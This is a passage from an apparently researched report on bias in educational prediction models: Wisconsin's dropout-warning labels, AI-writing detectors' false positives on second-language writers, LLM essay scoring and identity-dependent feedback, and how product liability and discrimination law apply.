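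Some schools used the scores in ways that could harm students. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. DPI had trained the system to predict graduation, not violence or disruption, and a false alarm could have made a child miss time in class. DPI could have warned schools against misusing the product in this way.

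Students who spoke to The Markup disliked the label. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a high school in Kenosha, said it made students of color feel "like they automatically have less". Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee and then a mostly White suburb, said that people who cared about her had given her a second chance, but that a label denied students that chance. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage students who were already struggling.

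These are the views of a few students, who were surprised to learn that DEWS existed. Its labels can't have discouraged them directly, so any harm would have had to come through adults who saw the labels. Townsend's account shows how that might happen, although the decision she describes had no stated connection to DEWS. After she had a difficult year, her counsellor declined to recommend her for advanced courses because of her grades. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she enrolled in two and enjoyed them. A counsellor who saw a red label might be quicker to decline such a recommendation, but The Markup did not measure whether labels changed what teachers or counsellors did.

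Staff in the Cudahy district, where Townsend and Newton went to school, first told The Markup that counsellors were excited about DEWS as a resource. After reading the outlet's findings, superintendent Tina Owen-Moore wrote that they "certainly" changed her perspective. DPI's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the system was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". That fairly describes the unequal graduation rates behind the false alarms, but her response doesn't address the complaint that schools were labelling children without knowing how to help them.

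Principals in Montana were more positive. Their system flags students as "at risk" when their chance of dropping out exceeds 15% and "extremely at risk" when it exceeds 35%. Many principals who often used it told Clausen and colleagues that the "at risk" group contained many false alarms, but that students flagged as "extremely at risk" almost certainly needed intensive support. Some schools checked flagged students before deciding what to offer and gave those at lower risk ordinary classroom support, so a false alarm would do a student very little harm.

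The comparison of students near the boundary between red and yellow is the only measurement of the label's overall effect in Wisconsin, because it captures any discouragement along with any help. Its interval makes it unlikely that a red label lowered these students' chance of graduating by more than about 2 percentage points. But the estimate covers only graduation. A student could still have graduated on time even if she spent months in a separate classroom or her counsellor steered her away from advanced courses.

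## AI-writing detectors and students who learned English later

A false alarm from an AI-writing detector can lead to an accusation of cheating, whereas one from Wisconsin's dropout system could lead to tutoring a student didn't need. A detector is a prediction model that scores how likely it is that an LLM wrote a text, and teachers use it on essays whose origin they usually can't establish. In 2023, a widely reported test found that detectors wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by people who had learned English as a second language. The best current products seem to make this mistake far less often, but few tests have used students' coursework, and even a modest false-positive rate in one group makes a flag much weaker evidence against students in that group.

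### How detectors score a text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text and calculates the probability of each word given the words before it. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so their prose is usually more predictable than a person's. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, define the entropy of a text of N words (strictly, words or pieces of words) as:

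entropy = −(1/N) × the sum of log P(word | all earlier words)

Perplexity, the more common measure, is e raised to the power of the entropy. If the model gave every word in an essay a probability of 1 in 20, the essay's perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity counts as a sign of machine writing. Some detectors also use burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across the text.

Other detectors are classifiers, which developers train on labelled human and machine texts to find whatever patterns distinguish the two. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Originality.ai and Pangram are trained classifiers. Both kinds of detector produce a score and need a threshold for flagging a text as machine-written.

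People writing in a second language tend to know fewer words and reuse familiar phrases, which makes their prose easier to predict. Their mistakes have the opposite effect, because a misspelt word is improbable. Al Ali and colleagues found that mistakes mattered more in Czech, which has complicated word endings, so learners' essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren. Vocabulary mattered more in the English essays from the 2023 test, where the average entropy was 2.5 for the learners and 3.0 for American children, or perplexities of about 12 and 20. The learners of Czech also wrote more predictably as they became more proficient. A student who has learned to avoid mistakes but still has a small vocabulary may therefore be at the greatest risk of being wrongly flagged.

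Academic conventions probably add to the problem. In *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026) studied manuscripts by one second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. They simulated detectors that looked for five signs of predictability, including formulaic phrases and a constant level of formality. One version flagged 62% of the manuscripts, and a stricter one flagged 38%. The study illustrates how such errors could arise but not how common they are, because it relied on simulated detectors and a single, atypical author.

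### The 2023 test

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written. The rate was close to zero for a set of college application essays, presumably by native speakers. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

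The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share of essays flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The first result is better evidence that vocabulary was responsible, because the detectors flagged fewer essays after an LLM had edited them. The second is ambiguous because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so some of the flags may have been correct.

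Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their study was a small pilot. Most of the detectors they tested were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese educational forum. Their writers also differed in age from the American 13-year-olds they were compared with, and wrote for different tasks and on different topics, so language may not explain the whole gap. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that such gaps may come partly from the conditions in which a group writes rather than from who its members are.

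### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Later tests mostly used writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is almost certainly human. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and Epoch AI used work by established writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic papers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays from applicants to an American master's programme in public policy. The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged these texts as AI-written.

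| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 everyday passages | 0–0.8%, by genre | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established writers | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.1%, by year | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |

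The first row makes the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's best threshold using the same passages they tested it on. They also tested an older open-source classifier, which wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of passages, depending on the genre.

The admissions essays are the most relevant to students. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. They don't give separate rates for these groups, but we can calculate a worst case. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants on average, and about a fifth of applicants had English test scores. If that share was the same before ChatGPT, and if every wrongly flagged applicant had taken an English test, about 4% of the test-takers would have had an essay flagged. A gap like the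 one in 2023 is therefore very unlikely among these applicants.

These were adults whose English was good enough for a competitive graduate programme, and they had time to revise. The result also depends on which label a school acts on. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" (partly human and partly machine-written). When Isley and colleagues counted that label as a flag, Pangram's false alarms rose to 1.4% to 2.8% of essays and affected 6% to 12% of applicants.

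Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the essays from the 2023 test. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no relationship to how predictable the text was, so something else must have caused the gap. In Czech, it flagged 2% of learners' essays and 1% of native schoolchildren's, a difference that could easily be chance. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues tested 16 systems on student essays in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025). Their employer, Pindrop, reports that most of the systems flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers', usually by a small amount.

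In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available research detectors on more than 100,000 pre-ChatGPT documents by non-native writers, and the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The highest rates are partly due to the researchers' use of one threshold for every detector. They also compared each document with a version that a professional human editor had corrected. Editing lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%, so hiring a proofreader could make a student less or more likely to be falsely flagged, depending on the detector.

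Vendors report better results. GPTZero says its version 5.0 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays. But those essays have been public since 2023, so a developer could have tuned a detector to them, which makes a perfect score weak evidence about new essays. Pangram's developers claim in the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) that it was 99% accurate on their own benchmark, with a false-positive rate about a third of GPTZero's. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, has claimed a false-positive rate of about 1%. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company reported a significant gap for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. None of the four tests in the table included Turnitin.

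A low false-positive rate can come with many misses. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labeled 27% to 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts fully human, depending on the field.

### When a student uses AI only for the wording

Karr and colleagues also asked an LLM to improve the prose of the abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023–25, the figures were 80% and 49%. The researchers then put AI-written text through a commercial "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. The detectors flagged at most about 4% of the results.

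The flags on the improved abstracts were correct in a narrow sense, because a machine had worked on the wording. But a university usually wants to know whether the student did the thinking. Machine wording is a proxy for that, as cost was a proxy for illness in the hospital risk score. It may be least accurate for English learners, because they have more reason to ask for help with their English. If a university allows such help but treats flags as evidence of cheating, it will penalise students who followed its rules, and it would penalise more of them if the detector identified machine wording perfectly.

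The experiment did not measure how often this happens. It used published abstracts, not student essays, and the instruction allowed more rewriting than a grammar check would.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, an LLM wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector flags 80 of those. The table shows how reliable a flag is at different false-positive rates among the 900 honest students. The last two rates are those of Plagramme and the average 2023 detector on the TOEFL essays.

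| False-positive rate | Honest students flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 81 | 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 89 | 10% |
| 10% | 90 | 170 | 53% |
| 23.1% | 208 | 288 | 72% |
| 61.3% | 552 | 632 | 87% |

Before the detector runs, the odds that an essay is machine-written are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the multiplier is 80 and the odds become about 9 to 1. If the false-positive rate is 10% instead, the multiplier is 8 and the odds become 8 to 9, slightly less than even.

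An AI-writing detector can have different false-alarm rates for native speakers and English learners. If it wrongly flags 1% of native speakers' essays and 10% of English learners' essays, a flag gives a teacher fairly good evidence that a native speaker used AI, but almost none that an English learner did. Such a detector is defective, in the everyday sense, for a class of English learners, even if it works well elsewhere. Reducing false alarms among learners without missing more machine-written text would make it fairer and more useful.

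A vendor's average false-positive rate can be low even when the rate for English learners is high. If learners write a tenth of all human essays, a false-positive rate of 10% for them and zero for everyone else averages out to 1%. Sensitivity can also differ between groups. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) found that four open-source detectors had particularly low detection rates for texts from under-represented groups. If a detector catches less of the machine writing in a group, a flag is even weaker evidence that someone in that group used AI.

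The more students use AI, the more often a flag is right. Turnitin (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the text in about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025. If 150 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, the share of flags that are wrong would fall from 10% to 7% at the lower false-positive rate and from 53% to 41% at the higher one. AI use may also be more common among learners. Isley and colleagues estimate that 69% of international applicants in 2025 submitted at least one AI-written essay, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. If so, a flag on a learner would be more reliable, but an honest learner would still have a 10% chance of a false flag. She could reasonably object to a university using her classmates' behaviour as evidence against her.

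An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay. If errors were independent, a 1% false-positive rate would give the student a 33% chance of at least one false flag over 40 essays. Errors probably aren't independent, because the same writing style can set off a detector repeatedly. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged several times, which a teacher could easily mistake for a pattern of cheating.

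Checking with a second detector helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. In the 2023 test, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, or 20%. If their errors had been independent, they would have all flagged no more than about 3%.

### What universities have done

In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Vice Provost Bill Davis (2026) told instructors that Washington State University ended its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the plagiarism checker. The university had used Turnitin on 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024. Davis calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags, a slight overestimate because the rate applies only to human-written work. He also cited higher reported error rates for English learners and neurodivergent students, and growing distress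 over accusations. He listed six other American universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases.

The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records complaints from some instructors that the university had withdrawn the tool mid-semester and that some courses could not easily replace written assignments.

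Vanderbilt University had made a similar calculation earlier. Anh Do reports in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that the university had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, so a 1% false-positive rate implied about 750 false flags. Vanderbilt switched the detector off.

Universities also cancel detectors for reasons other than accuracy. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) cites budget, privacy and equity, as well as doubts about how well the product works. Arcadia University did not renew its AI detection contract because the new terms let Turnitin use students' papers to develop AI products, and Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports a similar objection in Britain. Other universities still pay for detection. Local News Matters found that California State University's campuses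 spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's AI detector in 2025.

### A flag as the start of a conversation

Do, who runs an education-technology company, argues that a detector's score "can justify a closer look, never a verdict". Karr and colleagues likewise recommend that teachers look at a student's drafts and ask her to explain her work. Such evidence can make up for an unreliable flag. If a gradual drafting history were ten times as common among honest students as among those who submit machine-written essays, finding one would cut the chance that a flagged learner's essay was machine-written from 47% to about 8%.

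Washington State already had a rule against relying on a detector alone, but a third of its hearings on alleged AI misuse between 2023 and 2025 ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered no other evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, so the figure is not an error rate. The rule protected students from punishment, but only after they had been accused and had gone through a hearing.

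A flagged student also has difficulty defending herself. A plagiarism checker can show the passage she supposedly copied, but a detector gives only a score, which she can't check or rebut. A learner who writes English better than she speaks it may then do badly in an interview about her essay.

A teacher who suspects AI use can lower a student's mark without discussing it with the student. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them probably AI-written. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essays as AI-written. A teacher who sees a false flag might do the same, and the student would not know there was anything to explain.

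But the same experiment supports using good detectors, because teachers will suspect students with or without software. GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays the officers suspected, and its false-positive rate on earlier essays was well below 1%. If it performs as well on coursework by English learners, it seems reasonable for a teacher to ask a flagged student privately about their drafts, and probably fairer than acting on a hunch. With a 10% false-positive rate, however, more than half of the conversations in the example would be with honest students.

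A university could estimate how often a detector wrongly flags its English learners by running it on essays they wrote before ChatGPT was released, if privacy rules allow. If the detector flagged none of 300 essays by different students, its false-positive rate for similar writing would probably be below 1%.

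## Automated essay scores and feedback that differ by student group

Schools also use AI to mark essays and comment on them. These are different products, even when one LLM does both. A score should match the mark a fair human would give, so a school can test it by having teachers mark the same essays. Feedback should improve the student's writing, which a school can test only by looking at what she writes later. If identical essays get different marks because of who wrote them, the scorer is faulty. Differences in feedback are harder to judge, because good teachers adapt their comments to the student.

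### How closely a machine matches human markers

Researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so being two points out counts four times as much as being one point out:

kappa = 1 − (total penalty) / (total penalty expected by chance)

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used an LLM to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, the English proficiency test, which human raters had placed in a low, medium or high band. The model was one band off on 2,685 essays and two bands off on 2. With one-band errors counted as 1 and two-band errors as 4, the total penalty was 2,693. Assigning the same marks at random would give a penalty of about 9,050. Kappa was therefore 1 − 2,693/9,050, or 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

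Kappa is a poor guide to fairness. German speakers had the lowest kappa in Gayed's test (0.53), even though the model scored them more generously than any other group. Nearly all their essays were medium or high, and kappa tends to fall when a group's essays are similar in quality, because more agreement is then expected by chance.

A difference in average marks doesn't prove bias, because one group may have been taught better and written better essays. Researchers therefore compare the machine's marks with human marks for the same essays. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, propose that a fair scorer should be about equally accurate in every group, with an average error close to zero in each. But average errors can differ between groups even when the scorer gives identical essays identical marks. If it almost never gives top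 marks, for example, the group with the largest share of excellent essays will lose the most marks on average. Comparing only essays with the same human mark helps to distinguish this effect from a penalty on the group itself.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, a large American testing organisation, had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. It used the same six-point scale and scoring guide as the human raters, and neither the model nor the raters were given the students' race. The Hechinger Report, which saw a June 2024 draft of the research, reported that GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8 and the humans 3.7. For Asian American students, the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students.

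Asian American students' extra loss may come from GPT-4o giving low scores to strong essays, whoever wrote them. The human raters gave 732 sixes and GPT-4o gave three, and Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection. If GPT-4o's scores rose by only two-thirds of a point for each point on the human scale, a group with a human average of 4.3 would lose 0.2 points more than a group with an average of 3.7, which is the size of the reported gap.

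That explanation suggests that GPT-4o may have been slightly harsh on Black students' essays too. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports average human marks of 2.6 for Black students and 3.1 for White students on other topics in the same collection. If Black students also had lower marks here, and weaker essays lost fewer points, they should have lost less than White students, but they lost about as much.

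Adding 0.2 points to every Asian American student's mark would close the gap, but identical essays would then get different marks depending on who wrote them. A better fix might be to show GPT-4o some marked essays, including some that received a six, since Johnson and Zhang gave it none. If the gap arises because GPT-4o gives too few high marks, this would help strong writers of every race.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, showed GPT-4o three marked examples, then compared its scoring errors on essays with the same human mark. The errors differed little between boys and girls. They differed more by first language, but only when GPT-4o had correctly guessed, in a separate session, whether the student was a native speaker. In those cases, first language accounted for about 9% of the variation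 in the errors.

This doesn't show that GPT-4o based its scores on a guess about students' backgrounds. Its guesses were right about 82% of the time, but 90% of the students were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate. The learners it identified correctly were probably those whose English was most obviously non-native, and features of their English could have caused both the correct guess and the scoring error.

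### TOEFL essays in eleven first languages

Gayed's test included far more second-language writers. Gayed further trained Gemma 3, an openly available LLM from Google, on 480 marked essays, then ran it on 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 languages. None of the essay questions in the test had appeared in training. The table covers the European and East Asian languages.

| First language | Essays humans rated high | Low essays the model marked too high | High essays the model marked too low |
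|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | 80% (of only 15) | 14% |
| French | 42% | 54% | 21% |
| Spanish | 42% | 56% | 25% |
| Italian | 28% | 46% | 29% |
| Chinese | 25% | 43% | 43% |
| Korean | 23% | 26% | 42% |
| Japanese | 17% | 36% | 48% |

A Japanese speaker whose essay deserved a high rating had nearly an even chance of getting a medium one, while a German speaker's chance was about one in seven. In every rating band, the model scored speakers of the European languages higher than speakers of the East Asian ones, by 0.21 points on a scale of 0 to 5 for low essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of those essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high.

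But essays in the same band aren't equally good. Human raters could have given a medium essay anything from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data give only the band. If most German speakers in the medium band had earned 3.5 and most Japanese speakers 2.5, even a perfect scorer would produce a gap between the groups. Gayed concludes that the data can't fully separate this explanation from bias.

The number of essays in each band allows a rough estimate. If human scores follow a bell curve within each of the two regional groups, the European speakers' medium essays would be about 0.1 points better on average, and their low essays hardly better. Chance in human marking would add to this difference, because when an essay from a generally strong group gets a low mark, it's more likely that the rater was too harsh. So better writing probably explains only part of the gap.

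Older scoring software sometimes erred in the opposite direction. According to The Hechinger Report, research from 2012 found that ETS's e-rater, which scores measurable features of a text, gave inflated TOEFL marks to students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The research is apparently *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012). Some students may have memorised well-built paragraphs that human raters could easily see were off topic. A scorer that gives such paragraphs high marks is a poor product even if every group memorises them equally often.

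Differences between groups can also be small. Badola and colleagues trained a scorer on 10,875 marked essays and tested it on 2,000 others. It scored every racial group slightly higher than humans did, by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. Its agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for White students and about 0.81 for the other groups. Badola and colleagues attribute this difference in agreement to White students' large share of the training essays. That seems doubtful, because kappa was almost the same for Asian students, who wrote 4% of those essays, as for Hispanic students, who wrote 28%.

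### Dialect and style

Students who grew up speaking English can also write in ways that a scorer might penalise. For the 2025 study *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues collected 394 written maths answers that contained a feature of African American Vernacular English, such as "He done more than Andre." They rewrote that feature in standard English in a copy of each answer, then had GPT-4o mark both versions from 0 to 4. The originals averaged 1.36 and the copies 1.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

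Based on the 95% interval, changing one feature is unlikely to raise the average mark by more than 0.13 points. But most copies still contained other dialect features or spelling mistakes, so writing in dialect throughout could have a larger effect.

Siedahmed and colleagues then told GPT-4o not to penalise the dialect. Marks rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the copies. They take this as a possible sign that GPT-4o had been reacting to something other than the maths. But the new instructions also dropped the requirement that an answer include a complete explanation to earn a 4, which could have raised the marks by itself.

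Essay marks seem more vulnerable to bias over writing style than maths marks. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 20 good answers each for essays, maths and programming, then made versions with grammar mistakes, informal language or non-native phrasing. They told two open models to mark the content and ignore the style. Informal essays still lost 1.9 points out of ten with Llama 3.3 and 1.2 with Qwen 2.5, and essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and 0.9 respectively. Marks for maths and programming barely changed.

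The lower marks for slang are a fault if the teacher has asked for a mark on content alone, as Jadhav and colleagues did, because the scorer is then measuring something else. Otherwise they aren't necessarily a fault, since a writing teacher may reasonably take marks off for slang. The figures are rough because they come from 20 invented essays per style, and rewriting an argument in slang may weaken it.

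### Whether human marks are a sound standard

Most of these tests treat the human mark as correct. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a collection of essays in which Asian students got slightly higher marks than Black students, even though the raters had received anti-bias training. It suggests that unequal schooling may explain the gap. If so, the marks could be accurate, and so could an automated scorer that reproduced them, although the unequal schooling would remain.

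Human raters can also be biased. Siedahmed and colleagues cite research in which human raters penalised dialect more heavily than weak writing, and GPT-4 was slightly less biased than the raters. An automated scorer that agreed perfectly with such raters would reproduce their bias, much as the hospital risk score reproduced unequal access to care, so disagreeing with them might make the scorer fairer.

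When automated and human essay scores differ, it isn't always clear which is wrong. On the GRE, a test for graduate school admission, e-rater and human raters gave noticeably different average marks to some demographic groups. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for the cause and found that humans seemed to apply rules and conditions, while e-rater added up weighted features. ETS used e-rater only to check the human marks and set a limit on how far the two could differ, which kept the differences from harming anyone's result.

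Schools can test human markers the same way researchers test software. They could give some teachers an essay written in dialect and others a copy changed to standard English, then compare the marks. If teachers give the dialect version a lower mark for its argument, their marks are a poor standard for judging the software.

### One essay, twelve descriptions of its writer

Feedback has no correct answer to compare it with, so researchers have looked at whether it changes with the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) varied only the description of the student, as medical researchers have done with patients. They used 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a hill on Mars that some people think aliens built. Four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3) commented on each essay 13 times, once with no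 description of the writer and 12 times with a sentence such as "The student is White" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

Tan and colleagues compared how often each word appeared to find out what changed. Suppose "powerful" appears 60 times in 100,000 words of feedback for students described as Black and 20 times in 100,000 words for students described as White. Its odds of appearing are three times as high for the Black students, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by its standard error, √(1/60 + 1/20) or 0.26, gives a z-score of about 4.3. A score above 1.96 would be unusual if the description had no effect on that word.

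The full method first adds counts to both sets, based on each word's overall frequency, so that a word that appears three times in one set and never in the other doesn't top the list. The researchers then removed words about the essay topics, kept words that stood out for more than one model, and listed the top 20 for each description. The table shows some of these words.

| Writer described as | Compared with | More common words | Less common words |
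|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| English learner | No description | spelling, verb, vocabulary, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, wonderful, feel | specific, example, data, contradict |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, start, love | clarity, structure, formal, nuanced |
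| Below standard | Above standard | spelling, error, unclear, proofread | compelling, depth, potential, nuanced |

Black students got more praise and less criticism of any kind, while White students got more advice to support their claims with evidence. English learners got more spelling and grammar corrections, and so did Hispanic students, although the description of them didn't mention language. One comment to a Hispanic student writing about the hill on Mars suggested that "your perspective and cultural background may shape how you view this discovery".

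The changes were consistent but affected a small share of the words. Excluding common words and topic words, the 20 words typical of feedback to Black students made up 1.0% of the feedback without a description and 2.9% with one. For English learners, the share of typical words rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. These increases are probably a little too large, because Tan and colleagues measured them in the same feedback they used to choose the words.

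The extra grammar correction for English learners is better established than the use of any particular word in feedback to Black students, because the word lists for race and sex overlapped by only 24% to 38% between the two essay topics, compared with 63% to 72% for the other descriptions. When the researchers gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

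Other feedback may not vary this way. *Fairness-aware artificial intelligence tutoring for multilingual learners* reports that the length and readability of GPT's spelling feedback did not differ significantly by first language. However, the evaluation used small groups, and a spelling correction leaves less room for stereotypes than a comment on an argument.

### When adapting to the student makes feedback worse

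Tan and colleagues write that adapting to students may be better than "blindness", or treating them all alike, provided that developers are open about the teaching approach behind it. The Hechinger Report notes that encouragement can build confidence, and that many educators think students engage more when teachers acknowledge their background. But a student who gets praise in place of criticism has fewer chances to improve. Tanya Baker, who runs the nonprofit National Writing Project, worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

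Human teachers make the same mistake. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan et al., 2026) cites research in which evaluators held back criticism of minority students' work because they feared looking racist. But in Tan and colleagues' view, a teacher who knows the student can decide case by case, whereas an LLM applies one pattern to everyone with the same label.

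A description of the student can improve feedback only if it adds useful information that isn't in the essay, as ethnicity added information about risk to the diabetes model. A student's race doesn't help the model judge whether her third paragraph needs evidence, and the model already has the paragraph. If the model asks a White student for evidence there but praises a Black student's experience instead, the Black student has received a worse product, even if the comment is kind.

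The case of English learners is less clear. Some extra attention to grammar could be good teaching, because someone still learning English may need an explanation of a verb tense that a native speaker merely mistyped. But comments on evidence and reasoning became less common, and English learners also need to learn how to argue. If a student has time to act on only five comments, a fifth comment about capital letters takes the place of one about her argument.

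Feedback can change in tone without becoming less useful to the student. One comment to an unmotivated student began "Interesting start!" and then asked for evidence from the article, which a good comment to a motivated student might also do. Word counts capture the friendlier tone but don't show whether the advice got worse. Testing that would require experienced teachers to read the feedback without seeing the student descriptions and judge whether it identified the essay's main weaknesses.

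Teachers can adapt feedback without describing the student's identity. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, interviewed Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach. She gives it her marking criteria and a goal, such as getting a student who usually writes one to three sentences to work up to four or five. Unlike a label such as "unmotivated", this tells the software what the student needs to practise next.

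Leaving out descriptions of students doesn't guarantee good feedback, however. When the models had no description, their comments were closer to those for students below the standard than for students above it, and Tan described them to The Hechinger Report as rather discouraging and focused on corrections. A product that gave everyone such comments would treat students equally but give many of them too little help with their ideas. Software connected to a school's records might also receive the descriptions without the teacher entering them. Tan recommends that teachers review comments before students see them, which would catch some of these problems but give up much of the speed that schools are paying for.

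None of this research measured whether students wrote better afterwards. Tan and colleagues cite early studies in which LLM feedback increased students' motivation and the effort they put into revising, but those gains don't show whether the differences between groups matter. A school district could test this by randomly assigning students to receive feedback written with or without a description of them, then having them write a new essay without help several weeks later. Giving English learners more grammar correction would be justified if they then wrote better essays, including better arguments, but not if their spelling improved while their arguments fell behind.

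Such a trial should use current products. As Sparks points out, the feedback study already lacked the newest models when she wrote about it in June 2026, and the scoring tests used GPT-4o and other models that newer ones have since overtaken. Tan and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because general improvements in LLMs don't determine how a model should respond to different students. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on the latest models.

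## When the law treats a biased model as defective or unlawful

Product liability law compensates people for injuries, which include a missed cancer but usually not an unfairly low mark from an automated scorer. Discrimination law covers a wider range of harms, but liability depends on how an institution treats people, not on whether its software works. A product can therefore work badly for its users without breaking either kind of law.

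### Unsafe designs and missing warnings

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and most states recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. This kind of defect seldom explains bias, because every copy of a model is the same. A design defect affects every copy. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they could have avoided if warned.

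In many states, an injured person who claims a design defect has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A performance gap alone doesn't prove this, because closing it may cause too many false alarms, as in the example of a lung disease that is rarer in young people. A better design is easier to show for the hospital risk score, because changing its target removed most of the bias, which is good evidence. A patient would still have to prove that the score kept her out of the programme and that being left out injured her.

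That last step, causation, is often the hardest. In the invented clinic with groups A and B, the model misses 10 of the 20 ill people in group B. Suppose a better design would have caught 18, including the 10 that the model did catch. It would have found eight of the ten missed patients, so each of the ten can argue that the defect probably caused her missed diagnosis. If the better design would have caught only 14, it would have found four of the ten, and none of them could show from statistics alone that she was probably one of the four. But because the product is software, she might be able to run her own scan through the better model and see whether it flags her.

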